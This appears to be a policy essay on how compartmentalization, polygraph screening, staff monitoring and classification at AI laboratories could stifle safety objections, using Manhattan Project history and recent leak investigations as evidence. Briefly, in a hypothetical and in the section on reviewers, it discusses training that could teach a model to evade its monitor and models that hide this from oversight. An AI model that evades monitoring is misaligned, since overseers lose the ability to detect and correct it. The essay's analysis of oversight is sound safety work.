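At ISL3 the training team's compartment is called ALPINE and Dr. Chen's is called SUMMIT. The owner of ALPINE authorises a transfer, and an ALPINE researcher writes a sanitised summary of how efficiency varies with the data, leaving out the techniques. Monitoring software raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. At ISL4 two people in ALPINE have to approve the request, and the summary carries a marker that identifies Dr. Chen's copy.

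At ISL5, Dr. Chen does not know who works in ALPINE. She sends her request to an administrative office whose staff are allowed to handle the paperwork but not the technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a storage device.

Dr. Chen gets a usable answer every time, while a thief who broke into her team's systems would get less and less. This is convincing as security design, but her question is an easy one because the training team has no reason to withhold the answer and can give it without revealing how the recipe works.

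### The same request about a danger

The scenario is about theft, and its authors do not apply it to safety. What follows is an extrapolation from their rules.

Suppose Dr. Chen notices that the latest training data contains many documents about how FrontierOrg's monitoring software detects a misbehaving model. The documents might be harmless, but if training also rewards models for not setting off the monitor, FrontierOrg may be teaching its next model to evade detection. Dr. Chen knows about the data but needs to find out about the reward to tell whether there is a danger.

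| Level | What she can learn | Whom she can ask | Who sees that she asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compartments | The whole recipe | Anyone on the training team | Dozens of colleagues in the channel |
| ISL1 | The whole recipe, by reading it herself | Anyone on the training team | Anyone she messages, and whoever checks the logs |
| ISL2 | Whatever the head of the training team puts in a summary | Her manager, who asks the head of the training team | Both managers |
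| ISL3 | A summary without the techniques | The owner of ALPINE | The owner, the summary's author and the security staff who receive the alert |
| ISL4 | A similar summary, marked as her copy | Two authorised people in ALPINE | Those two, the author and the staff who run the transfer |
| ISL5 | Whatever two strangers write and a security officer approves | An office whose staff may not handle technical content | The office, the two authors and the security officer |

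At ISL2 her request depends on two managers, either of whom may have approved the training run that worries her. A friend on the training team could still tell her about it over lunch, because the only barriers are custom and an ordinary secrecy agreement.

From ISL3 onward, the summary becomes the main obstacle. Its author could answer the original question without mentioning the techniques, but answering this one requires describing them. The author would also need to understand why the question matters, and Dr. Chen can't fully explain that without telling someone in ALPINE about SUMMIT's data.

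If the reply is vague, a careful researcher would ask other teams, such as the one that runs the monitoring software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a pattern of requests to several compartments "is itself a signal" that someone is collecting secrets. A thorough safety inquiry would therefore look a lot like espionage until somebody asked the researcher what she was doing.

At ISL4 the restrictions also cover her own writing. The operating system tags any document she bases on the ALPINE summary and blocks her from saving it to an unapproved destination without a recorded exemption. She might need an exemption to send a warning to the company's safety committee. At ISL5 the office that handles her request could not tell an urgent warning from a routine query.

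These records could also help her. ISL4 calls for security logs on media that nobody can overwrite. If FrontierOrg later denied that anyone had raised the problem, the logs would show that she had asked, and when. But FrontierOrg would hold the logs, so they would protect her only if an outside investigator could obtain them.

### How many people have to know

The number of people who know about a dangerous decision can greatly affect the chance that someone objects. Nobody has measured how often AI staff object to decisions they think unsafe, but suppose, as an illustration, that *n* people know and each objects with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one objects is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 2%, that chance is about 98% when 200 people know and about 18% when only 10 do.

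People do not actually decide independently, because they have the same managers and hear about the same dismissals. Suppose that half the time everyone is too frightened to speak, and the other half each person objects with probability 4%, so the average is still 2%. With 200 informed people, the chance of at least one objection drops from 98% to 50%, but with 10 people it barely changes, from 18% to 17%. If a company's staff are already afraid, compartmentalization therefore reduces the chance of an objection by less than the simple formula suggests.

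Employees are also more likely to object when their colleagues do. Few of the more than 700 OpenAI employees who threatened to leave in November 2023 would have done so alone. Compartmentalization makes objecting together harder, because people who share a doubt may never find each other.

One advantage of a smaller group is that its members cannot assume somebody else will speak up. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Among those who believed nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others could hear. Ten researchers who knew that only they could see a danger might each feel more responsible for raising it. But the students risked almost nothing by fetching help, whereas a researcher who objects can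 lose their career, so the effect may be much weaker at work.

None of this helps when people can see the danger only by combining facts from two compartments. If 100 people in SUMMIT know about the data, 100 in ALPINE know about the reward, and nobody knows both, then *n* is zero, and so is the chance that someone objects to the combination, however brave the staff are. Dr. Chen could still object to the half she knows, but a manager could truthfully reply that the data is harmless by itself.

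### Groves's rules

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, is the best-documented test of how compartmentalization affects scientists who come to doubt their work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, compartmentalized almost everything. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, employees could have only the classified information they needed for their jobs. Under the regulations, they worked in small teams and were not "permitted to inspect or discuss the work being done by others". Project officials even split up factory blueprints and orders for raw materials so that nobody could infer the purpose.

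In June 1943 Groves met Oppenheimer, from Los Alamos, and Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory. They agreed what information the two laboratories could exchange and named the people who could exchange it. Weapons and the timetable were among the forbidden subjects. Someone who wants to stop a decision needs to know the timetable, and Leo Szilard, a physicist in Chicago, had to guess it. He realised that a test was near when officials suddenly banned telephone calls to Los Alamos, according to *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* by Howard Gest, a chemist on the project who signed the petition.

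Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. Scientists had failed to see that they could produce enough uranium-235, he said, because "the two two's were in a different compartment" and nobody put them together. The National Counterintelligence Center also quotes the physicist Edward Condon, who left Los Alamos after a month, partly because he found the policy depressing. Szilard opposed the policy, and the eighteen months is his own estimate. He was describing a missed opportunity, but staff could miss a danger in the same way.

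### The Franck Report

On June 1, 1945, a committee advising the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Compton briefed his Chicago staff the next day. *The Franck Report and Its Critics* describes a flurry of activity after the briefing. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), a group led by the physicist James Franck then formed a committee to study how the bomb should be used. They could respond because Compton, a manager with access to the policy discussion, had told them about it.

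Nine days later Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, described themselves as a "small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that the rest of mankind knew nothing about. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control of nuclear weapons and set off an arms race. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to United Nations representatives in a desert or on a barren island. The surviving original, one of six copies, has a secrecy stamp on its cover and a warning about the Espionage Act, which makes disclosing defence secrets a crime.

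Compton forwarded the report to Stimson on June 12 but added his own doubts (Burr 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). He, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence made up the panel of senior scientists who advised Stimson's committee. On June 16 the panel told Stimson that it could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Stimson's assistant, George Harrison, summarised the Franck group's arguments for him ten days later.

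The objection had therefore reached the right office in time, and people who understood it had considered it and disagreed, as they were entitled to do. But the Franck group depended on Compton to present its case, and he was one of the advisers who rejected it.

### The Szilard petition

Szilard next tried to reach President Truman. In early July he sent a draft petition to colleagues at Oak Ridge, where the project had its uranium plants, and at Los Alamos. In the covering letter, published by the archivist Gene Dannen as *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he argued that the public's ignorance made the scientists more responsible, since "they alone are in a position to form an opinion". The final version, Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated July 17, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan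 had refused them. Even then, he was to weigh the moral responsibilities first.

Seventy people in Chicago signed that version, including Szilard. Gest counted about 152 signatures in the archive on three versions from Chicago and Oak Ridge, though the loose sheets make it hard to get an exact total. He also cites the writer Peter Wyden's account that military authorities stopped the petition from circulating further at Oak Ridge. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate it.

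Szilard's colleagues pressed him to use official channels, so he gave the petition to Compton on July 19. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent it to Groves on July 25. It arrived at Stimson's office on August 1, and Harrison put it in a secret file. An American plane dropped the bomb on Hiroshima five days later. Truman, who had been in Europe for the Potsdam conference, never saw the petition.

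The petition took 13 days to get from Compton to Stimson's office. Distance does not explain the delay, since the project tested the first bomb in New Mexico on July 16 and Harrison cabled the result to Stimson at Potsdam the next day, according to Burr. The Nuclear Museum blames Groves, saying he made every effort to keep the petition from Truman.

Nichols had recommended sending the petition to the president. In a letter that Gest quotes, he explained that this would help confine the scientists' activities to "proper channels". A 1946 War Department memorandum gives three reasons for filing the petition instead: the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to express their views through the panel, and the president was out of the country.

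Nichols also told Groves that the petitions, taken together, supported the plans for using the bomb. He cited a poll of Chicago scientists in which 15% wanted whatever military use would end the war fastest and 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender. In his memoirs he added the two figures and reported that 61% favoured using the bomb in a military setting. But in 1960 *U.S. News & World Report* combined the 46% with those who preferred a demonstration in the United States, and found that 72% wanted a demonstration before full use. A leader who learns of dissent only through intermediaries also gets their interpretation of it.

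Gest doubted that the petition could have changed Truman's mind, and nothing in the record suggests that it would have. Officials who thought the question was closed stopped it before it reached him. But compartmentalization did not stop these scientists from objecting. They knew what the bomb could do, and their argument was moral, so they did not need to combine technical facts from different laboratories. Without that knowledge, many of the project's other workers could not have made the same objection. Oak Ridge's own newspaper described plants that took in huge quantities of material and produced nothing anyone could see.

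Knowing about the bomb was not enough to produce dissent either. Oppenheimer had persuaded Groves to let scientists inside Los Alamos discuss it fairly freely, yet the petitions came from Chicago and Oak Ridge, whose scientists knew less about the weapon. Chicago had finished most of its work by then, which gave people time to think. Los Alamos was still racing to finish, and Oppenheimer, its director, opposed the petition.

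Officials then hid the fact that anyone had objected. When Szilard tried to publish the petition after the war, Groves wanted it classified as secret. An officer explained to Szilard that readers might otherwise conclude there had been "some dissension in the project". The petition stayed secret until 1958. The Franck Report came out in 1946, but Wellerstein (2012) shows in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* that officials first removed political passages with no technical content, including a warning that other nations might come to see the United States as a new Germany.

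Szilard had told his colleagues that they could speak without risking life or liberty, and he seems to have been right. But the file with his petition also has two later lists that rate signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and often record when they left the project. Dannen infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. That may be true, though many scientists were leaving anyway after the war.

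### Leaks and dissent

The Manhattan Project's security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases in which secret information reached unauthorised people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. Most seem to have resulted from careless talk. In one case, Protestant ministers in the South were preaching about the energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Employees who broke the rules usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act.

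The number of leaks is therefore a poor measure of dissent. Unlike the leakers, the known dissenters put their names on documents and sent them to officials with a right to read them. People may have acted out of conscience in a few of the 1,500 cases, but the published figures do not count those cases separately.

The most damaging spies, physicist Klaus Fuchs and army sergeant David Greenglass, passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, and the project's agents did not find out until after the war. An AI company that investigated every unauthorised disclosure would probably catch gossips most often. Objectors would be the easiest to identify because they sign their names.

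### What compartments protect

Fuchs's case also shows why a company would want compartments. Los Alamos was the project's most internally open laboratory, and he learned a substantial part of what was needed to build the bomb. Strict compartments would have left him with much less. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the same case for ISL4, where even an agent planted on the staff by a foreign state should have access to only one area of research.

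Compartments can also give an objector more leverage. A researcher who finds a dangerous technique could ask the company to restrict it to a few people, so that colleagues on other projects do not use it. If the researcher then refuses to continue, people outside that group cannot easily take over work they have never seen. But ISL4 weakens this leverage by requiring people in powerful roles to take holidays and rotate duties, so that others temporarily do their jobs.

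Safety teams could benefit from having their own compartment. Developers would find it harder to train a model to pass tests they could not see in advance, and employees could report concerns without their managers reading the reports. But a company could set up such a compartment and still hide dangerous work from its safety team, so the benefit depends on whether the team can see what developers are doing.

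### Reviewers who see across compartments

The obvious remedy is to let a few safety reviewers into every compartment, so that someone could combine Dr. Chen's fact with ALPINE's. In December 1942 Compton similarly suggested that the atomic project needed more "responsible persons who are free of compartmentalization", according to the National Counterintelligence Center. He was worried about scientific delays, but people with that access could also look for dangers.

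A small group can make up for its size if objecting is its job. In the illustrative formula, ten reviewers would match 200 ordinary employees if each reviewer had about a one-in-three chance of objecting to a dangerous decision. But the reviewers would have to be more independent than the four scientists who advised Stimson. Those scientists could see most of the atomic project, but three of them ran its laboratories.

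The remedy, a reviewer with access to every compartment, conflicts with the strictest security rules. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that at ISL5, staff in the most sensitive compartments should work in only one, or in a "tightly related set". Moving to another requires a formal review and sometimes a cooling-off period. Even at ISL4, no single insider should be able to obtain a complete set of insights. These restrictions make sense, because a foreign intelligence service that recruited such a reviewer would get everything the compartments were meant to keep apart.

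Some arrangements come closer to satisfying both aims:

- **Reviewers for pairs of compartments.** Five compartments make ten pairs, so ten reviewers could cover every pair while each saw only two compartments. Twenty compartments would need 190 reviewers, and nobody would notice a danger that depended on three. ISL5 would allow this only for compartments that counted as tightly related.
- **Reviewers who move.** A reviewer could work in ALPINE, wait out the cooling-off period and then join SUMMIT, remembering what they had learned. This respects the ban on simultaneous access, but the model might be finished before the reviewer arrived.
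- **A reviewer inside each compartment.** All of them would answer the same list of questions for a central safety team, such as whether the training method rewards a model for avoiding the monitor. A yes or no reveals very little of the recipe, so this fits ISL5 best. It works only for dangers that someone has thought to ask about.

An AI system could compare the compartments instead, but it would need the same access as a human reviewer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worry that internal AI tools might reveal one compartment's secrets to people in another. A specialist interviewed by Fortune (2026) described a similar problem with AI assistants that handle confidential files: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." An AI reviewer that could send out only a short warning would leak less. But if the company's models may have learned to evade detection, the company should not rely on one of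 them to report it.

The best compromise is probably a reviewer in every compartment, plus two or three people with authority to look into any compartment when the answers suggest a problem. Those two or three would need heavy protection against bribery and coercion, and ISL5 would need a written exception for them. This would weaken security, but a project's leaders presumably need to know what all of its compartments are doing to run it, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say how the one-compartment rule would apply to them. If only the leaders are exempt, nobody will be able to put the facts together except the people whose decisions might need to be challenged.

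## Polygraphs and monitoring of staff

Compartments limit what each employee knows, and security officers use polygraphs and monitoring to learn what employees do with that knowledge, including whom they tell. Both tools are meant to catch spies and thieves, but they can also expose someone who has made a lawful complaint.

### What a polygraph measures

A polygraph records a person's heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and sweating while they answer questions. An examiner infers whether the person is lying from reactions that differ from their normal level. Thomas Mauriello, a former Defense Department agent who has carried out about 1,200 tests, explains in Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025) that the machine detects the body's response to a threat, not lies, and that a question can feel threatening for many reasons.

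The examiner first interviews the person, often showing them the questions in advance to calm them. The test has about a dozen questions, and afterwards the person can talk through the results. Mauriello thinks polygraphs are most useful for getting people to confess, and some have confessed to him before he attached the sensors.

A polygraph test about a known incident is easier to interpret than a screening test, because a question like "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer. Screening involves no specific incident, so the examiner has to ask broader questions, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. An AI researcher who once described a training method to an outside evaluator might not know whether the honest answer is yes. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), still the standard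 review of the science, found no agency with clear and stable criteria for judging such answers.

The council estimated accuracy from 57 studies, most of them of low quality. All of them concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. The council concluded that such tests can tell lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least among people who have not learned to beat them. Screening is almost certainly less accurate.

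The council also cited evidence that truthful people may react like liars if others already believe they are guilty. A known critic whom everyone suspects of a leak is in that position, while a professional spy may have trained to defeat the test.

### Ten spies among 10,000

To show what screening can achieve, the council imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, which is higher than the research supports. Examiners can choose a sensitive threshold, which fails people for fairly weak reactions, or a strict one, which fails only those with strong reactions. The table shows the council's results and what the same rates would mean for an AI laboratory with 2,000 staff, two of them spies.

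| Staff tested | Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, including 10 spies | Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| 10,000, including 10 spies | Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 |
| 2,000, including 2 spies | Sensitive | 1.6 on average | 0.4 on average | About 320 |
| 2,000, including 2 spies | Strict | 0.4 on average | 1.6 on average | About 8 |

At the sensitive threshold, 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal government employees fail, or 16%. At that rate, about 320 of the laboratory's 1,998 loyal staff would fail. The test also catches 80% of spies, or an average of 1.6 of the laboratory's two. About 321 people would therefore fail, and the chance that any one of them is a spy is 1.6 ÷ 321, or about one in 200. At the strict threshold, nearly all the loyal staff pass, but each spy also has an 80% chance of passing. If the two spies' results are independent,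 both pass 64% of the time.

Doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they can normally follow up a positive result with a more accurate test. The council pointed out that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph. The laboratory would have to investigate about a sixth of its staff by other means.

Polygraph screening is a poor way to find spies because they are rare. It is better, though still poor, at finding staff who talk to outsiders, if they are more common. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 staff have discussed a safety worry with an outsider, and the examiner asks about that instead of spying. At the same rates, 160 of them would fail, along with 288 of the other 1,800. More than a third of those who failed would have talked to an outsider about safety, whereas only one in 200 of those who failed the spying test would be a spy.

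### Evidence since 2003

Later research has not shown that the polygraph works as a screening tool. In 2019 the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed the studies published since the council's report and judged that its conclusions still stood. A 2011 survey by the American Polygraph Association, the examiners' professional body, was more favourable, putting accuracy at about 87%, excluding inconclusive results. Even if that figure held for screening and applied equally to liars and truthful people, about 260 of the laboratory's loyal staff would fail.

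Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nine years and passed two polygraphs in that time. Polygraph screening is meant to catch spies like him, though one case cannot establish an error rate.

The evidence on deterrence is thin too. The National Research Council thought polygraphs probably deter some violations and prompt some admissions, as long as people believe they work. According to CBS News' *DNI Tulsi Gabbard orders U.S. intel agency leaders to stem leaks*, an intelligence official said in October 2025 that a lack of polygraphs had emboldened former intelligence staff to spy for adversaries. The official attributed this to internal findings but could not give details of the study or its date. If fear of the test does deter people, it will also affect employees who are not spies, because anyone who expects a question about outside contacts has a reason to avoid even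 lawful ones.

### After a failed or inconclusive test

The National Research Council advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for acting against an employee. Federal rules partly follow this advice. The adjudicative guidelines, as quoted by ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with clearances, bar agencies from acting on an examiner's reading of the charts without other significant information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on use of polygraph examination results* applies a similar rule to the Energy Department and its contractors, and also covers inconclusive results.

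The Defense Department's rule is weaker. According to the trade blog post *Failing a Polygraph and Keeping Your Job*, officials may not punish someone solely because a test was unresolved, but they may deny or temporarily suspend that person's access to Top Secret material. A researcher could therefore keep their job and salary but be unable to do work that requires that access. The result can also affect later applications. ClearanceJobs' *The Three Ways to Fail a Polygraph* (2022) reports that two immigration and border agencies routinely rejected applicants solely because they had failed a polygraph elsewhere.

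Examiners must get an employee's signed consent before each polygraph session, but an employee who refuses without reasonable cause may lose their clearance under ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 2* (2020), which sets the rules for polygraphs in security vetting.

Most of these protections apply only when an agency acts solely on polygraph results. An examiner who sees a reaction will usually ask what the employee was thinking about. If an anxious employee mentions a conversation with a journalist, the agency has the other information it needed.

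### When a laboratory's staff could face a test

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from giving lie-detector tests. An employer can break the law just by asking a candidate whether they would take one, according to ClearanceJobs' *Is Asking a Candidate to Take a Polygraph Violating the Employee Polygraph* (2026). AI companies therefore cannot include polygraphs in the routine integrity tests that RAND recommends.

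The act does not apply to government employers, so officials could test researchers the government employed directly. Under the U.S. Code's *Exemptions* (2024), the federal government may also test "any employee of any contractor" of the Defense Department as part of its counterintelligence work. Only the government, not the contractor, may give these tests, according to the eCFR's *Exemption for national defense and security*.

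The Defense Department exemption, read literally, covers everyone at a company with a Pentagon contract, including people who work only on a consumer chatbot. But an exemption from the polygraph ban does not by itself authorise officials to test anyone, and the Pentagon's screening rules concern access to Top Secret and intelligence material. Researchers would probably be tested only when they joined highly classified work, so more of them would face tests if the government classified more of their company's research.

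The Energy Department has a narrower exemption, limited to contractors' work on atomic energy defence. Harris and Harris suggested that this department supervise a national AI project. Unless officials could count AI as atomic defence work, they would have to employ the researchers directly, find another exemption or ask Congress for a new one. PolicyRisk's *Exemptions* lists other exemptions for people who work for the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency or FBI contractors.

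A private company investigating a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage, can already ask an employee to take a polygraph test if the employee had access to the missing property and the company reasonably suspects them. It must give the employee its reasons in writing, and it cannot punish a refusal or a failed test without other evidence. An AI developer whose training recipe had been stolen could probably use this exemption.

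### Reagan's leak directive

Presidents have wanted to use polygraphs against leakers for decades. In March 1983 Ronald Reagan, who said he'd "had it up to my keister" with leaks, signed National Security Decision Directive 84 (NSDD 84), *Safeguarding National Security Information* (The White House, 1983). The directive required agencies to change their rules so that they could make employees with access to classified information take a polygraph during a leak investigation. Anyone who refused faced "adverse consequences", according to a report by the U.S. House of Representatives.

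The directive affected about 2.5 million government employees and 1.5 million contractor employees, according to *National Security Decision Directive 84 and Proposed Revisions to DOD Directive 5210.48* (1983), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO's *Polygraph and Prepublication Review Policies of Federal Agencies* reports 43 unauthorised disclosures at four agencies in 1983. It also reports that 11,178 employees at nine agencies took polygraphs that year, for all purposes.

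Journalists, unions and members of Congress objected to the tests and to a rule that officials submit their writing for approval. Congress delayed the directive, and the administration retreated in early 1984, as Time's *Big Brother backs down* reported. Reagan tried again with another directive in 1985. His secretary of state, George Shultz, threatened to resign rather than take a test, and officials excused him. *Polygraphs and Leaks* (Aftergood, 2012) quotes Shultz as later saying that "management through fear and intimidation" does not promote honesty or protect security.

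Reagan's plans probably failed because they were public and covered people as powerful as Shultz. Something similar happened in spring 2025, when the Pentagon began using polygraphs to find leakers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon plans widespread random polygraphs, NDAs to stanch leaks* (2025) reports that Patrick Weaver, an adviser to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, complained to the White House that he and his team might have to take one, and the White House temporarily stopped the practice. Few AI researchers could get the White House to intervene in this way.

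### Leak polygraphs in 2025 and 2026

Since early 2025, several American agencies have used polygraphs to look for people who talk to the press, and some reported questions went beyond secrets. Marcus's *The FBI is using lie detectors to test employee loyalty* relays a New York Times report that the FBI questioned dozens of its staff and asked a senior employee whether they had said anything negative about its director, Kash Patel. Michael Feinberg, a former senior agent, says the bureau threatened him with a polygraph over his friendship with Peter Strzok, a former official it had fired for anti-Trump messages. Feinberg resigned without taking the test. The FBI declined to comment on what it called personnel matters.

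In May 2026, after The Atlantic published an unflattering article about Patel, news outlets further reported that he had ordered polygraph tests for more than two dozen members of his security detail and other staff, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FBI Director Kash Patel targets press* (2026). Patel told the Senate, "I don't order any polygraph tests." Anonymous sources told the New York Times that he had ordered them. Most of the evidence about the FBI's polygraph questions also comes from anonymous sources, so it is good reason for concern but not proof.

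In February 2025 Kristi Noem, then secretary of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ordered examiners to ask in every polygraph about unauthorised communications with the media and nonprofit organisations. Bloomberg Government's *Noem Directs Polygraph Use to Target Homeland Security Leaks* (2025) first reported the order, and AntiPolygraph.org, a campaign site, later obtained the memo and quoted it in *DHS Secretary Kristi Noem’s Anti-Leak Polygraph Directive Disclosed*. Noem justified the order by saying that leaks harm immigration enforcement. If officials asked the same question in an AI project, it would cover unauthorised conversations with METR, the nonprofit evaluator at the centre of Tomek Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI.

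In October 2025 the Washington Post reported a draft Pentagon plan for random polygraph tests among more than 5,000 headquarters staff. The deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, argued in the draft that protecting sensitive information was paramount for national security and the safety of troops. A Pentagon spokesman called the report untrue. Loving (2026) reports in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* that in August 2026 investigators tested about 50 members of the Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officers, and asked whether they had given unauthorised information to journalists. The investigation included leaks behind stories about a munitions shortage caused by the Iran war.

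In the most recent case, in November 2026, the attorney general's chief of staff gave political appointees at the Justice Department 48 hours to admit to a leak or face possible polygraphs, according to *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* (McHardy, 2026). A spokesperson said leaks about investigations could compromise national security, endanger the public and hinder prosecutions.

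These reasons are serious, since a leaked raid or troop movement can get people killed. But a leak about a munitions shortage can also reveal something to the public that its leaders would rather hide, and the examiner asks the same question in both cases. DHS employees told a newspaper that the scale of the testing and the apparently random selection of staff had a chilling effect, the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports. Mark Zaid, a whistleblower lawyer, thought the Pentagon's plan had more to do with loyalty than foreign espionage. A former senior defence official agreed it was a scare tactic, but said there might be "some goodness" in it.

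Leaders have also exempted their own allies from polygraphs. Patel waived the test for his deputy, Dan Bongino, and two other senior staff, according to Defense One's *FBI Director Kash Patel waived polygraph tests for deputy, senior staff* (2025). Insiders said no previous deputy director had received access to such sensitive secrets without passing the bureau's standard background check.

A leak inquiry at an AI laboratory could also implicate innocent staff. If the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed had worked on a classified government project, officials could have polygraphed the whole safety team to find out who had talked to The Information. If the team had 50 members and none had leaked, about eight would still fail at the sensitive threshold.

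### How monitoring removes anonymity

Unlike occasional polygraph tests, monitoring is constant and gives staff no chance to refuse. Because spies are rare, software that flags unusual behaviour is likely to flag more loyal staff than spies, as polygraphs do. If it wrongly flagged 1% of loyal staff each month, a laboratory of 2,000 would get about 20 false alerts, some of which could be triggered by employees gathering evidence for a complaint.

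An employer can use logs to identify a complainant even without an alert. In 2017 the National Security Agency learned that a news outlet had a copy of one of its secret reports. Its records showed that six people had printed the report and that one of them, a contractor named Reality Winner, had emailed the outlet from a work computer. Winner's disclosure was illegal, but the same kind of search would also identify someone who complained lawfully. If a regulator's letter to a company drew on three documents, the company could check who had opened all three.

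Canary traps, the slightly altered copies in RAND's plan, can expose even an employee who complains to a regulator in confidence, because the regulator may quote an altered sentence when it asks the company to explain. The regulator can reduce this risk by paraphrasing, or by demanding the whole set of documents from the company and quoting from those.

Rules on reporting relationships limit dissent more slowly. If staff must declare friendships with journalists, foreign researchers or people at rival companies, the security office has a list of likely confidants before anyone complains. Michael Feinberg's account shows how a friendship can become grounds for a polygraph test.

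Monitoring has also caught protected whistleblowing by accident. In 2018 Senator Chuck Grassley published two 2014 notices to Congress from the intelligence agencies' inspector general. While monitoring government computers for security threats, CIA staff had collected emails in which congressional staff and the official in charge of whistleblower protection discussed whistleblower cases. The inspector general warned that this could compromise whistleblowers' confidentiality and discourage others.

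Executives may also look for complainants on purpose. In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, had the bank's security team try to identify the author of an anonymous letter. The team failed, and British regulators later fined Staley more than £640,000. An AI laboratory with the logs and marked documents that RAND recommends would be much more likely to succeed. Employees can hardly rely on SB 53's anonymous reporting channel if their managers can search the logs.

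### Limits on questions and logs

Government rules already set some limits. The Intelligence Community's *Conduct of Polygraph Examinations for Personnel Security Vetting* requires examiners to define a "protected disclosure" before they ask about leaks, so an employee who has taken a concern to an inspector general can truthfully deny leaking. It also defines a leak as passing classified information to someone unauthorised to have it, so criticising a director does not count. The DHS memo has no such definition in the passage that orders the question about the media and nonprofits.

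The government-wide directive also restricts examiners to relevant national security matters. It covers only tests for clearances and sensitive positions, not those for criminal investigations or decisions about whether someone is suitable for a job. An agency that wanted to ask broader questions could try to classify a test under one of those excluded purposes. An AI project would need to use the same list of permitted questions for every test and record each test so that an outside reviewer could check it.

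President Obama's 2011 order on insider-threat programmes forbids using them to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower law protects. RAND recommends that companies copy the federal surveillance at SL4, and a company that does so should copy this restriction too. Its software would then ignore contacts with a fixed list of recipients, such as the attorney general, inspectors general and an employee's lawyer, and investigators could not search for those contacts.

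A spy could try to abuse such an exemption, so it should cover the contact itself and a modest amount of text, but not bulk copying. This limit would protect model weights but not research insights, so the company would have to accept some risk or arrange for sensitive complaints to go only to recipients with secure systems.

Separate custody of the logs would help against executives like Staley. A team outside the normal management chain could hold the logs and release a person's records only for a written reason, which an independent reviewer would later check. Investigators chasing a fast-moving theft would need an emergency exception, also reviewed afterwards. But anyone who can appoint or dismiss that team can probably still get the logs.

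## Classification, secrecy agreements and review before publication

Polygraphs and access logs can show who spoke. The consequences for that person depend largely on whether the government has classified what they said, so a disclosure that breaches a contract at one company can be a crime at another.

### What the government may classify

Officials classify most American secrets under an order that President Obama signed in December 2009, the White House's *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (2009). It sets four conditions:

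- an official with the authority to classify has to make the decision;
- the US government must own or control the information, or have produced it, or have had someone produce it;
- the information must belong to one of eight categories, which include "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" and scientific or technological matters relating to national security;
- the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

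The second condition keeps most of a private laboratory's findings out of the classification system. If Anthropic's engineers discover, at the company's expense, that a model hides its reasoning, the government does not own or control that discovery, so no official can classify it, however alarming it is.

A government contract changes this, because the company then produces information for the government. A contractor's employee who creates something that seems to need classifying must protect it as if it were classified and send it to the agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Such contracts are already in place. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that eight leading AI companies agreed in May 2026 to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks.

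The government can also create secrets about a company's model by testing it. The White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, with results shared with developers "as appropriate". An engineer might therefore know how a model scored on both the company's tests and the government's, but risk prison only for revealing the government's score.

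The 2009 order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, or to prevent embarrassment. This ban is limited because it depends on the official's purpose, and an official can usually give a security reason as well. Federal courts have accepted that a genuine secret can stay classified even if it also reveals illegal conduct. Officials are supposed to leave information unclassified when they have significant doubt about whether to classify it, but the same clause creates no right that a court could enforce.

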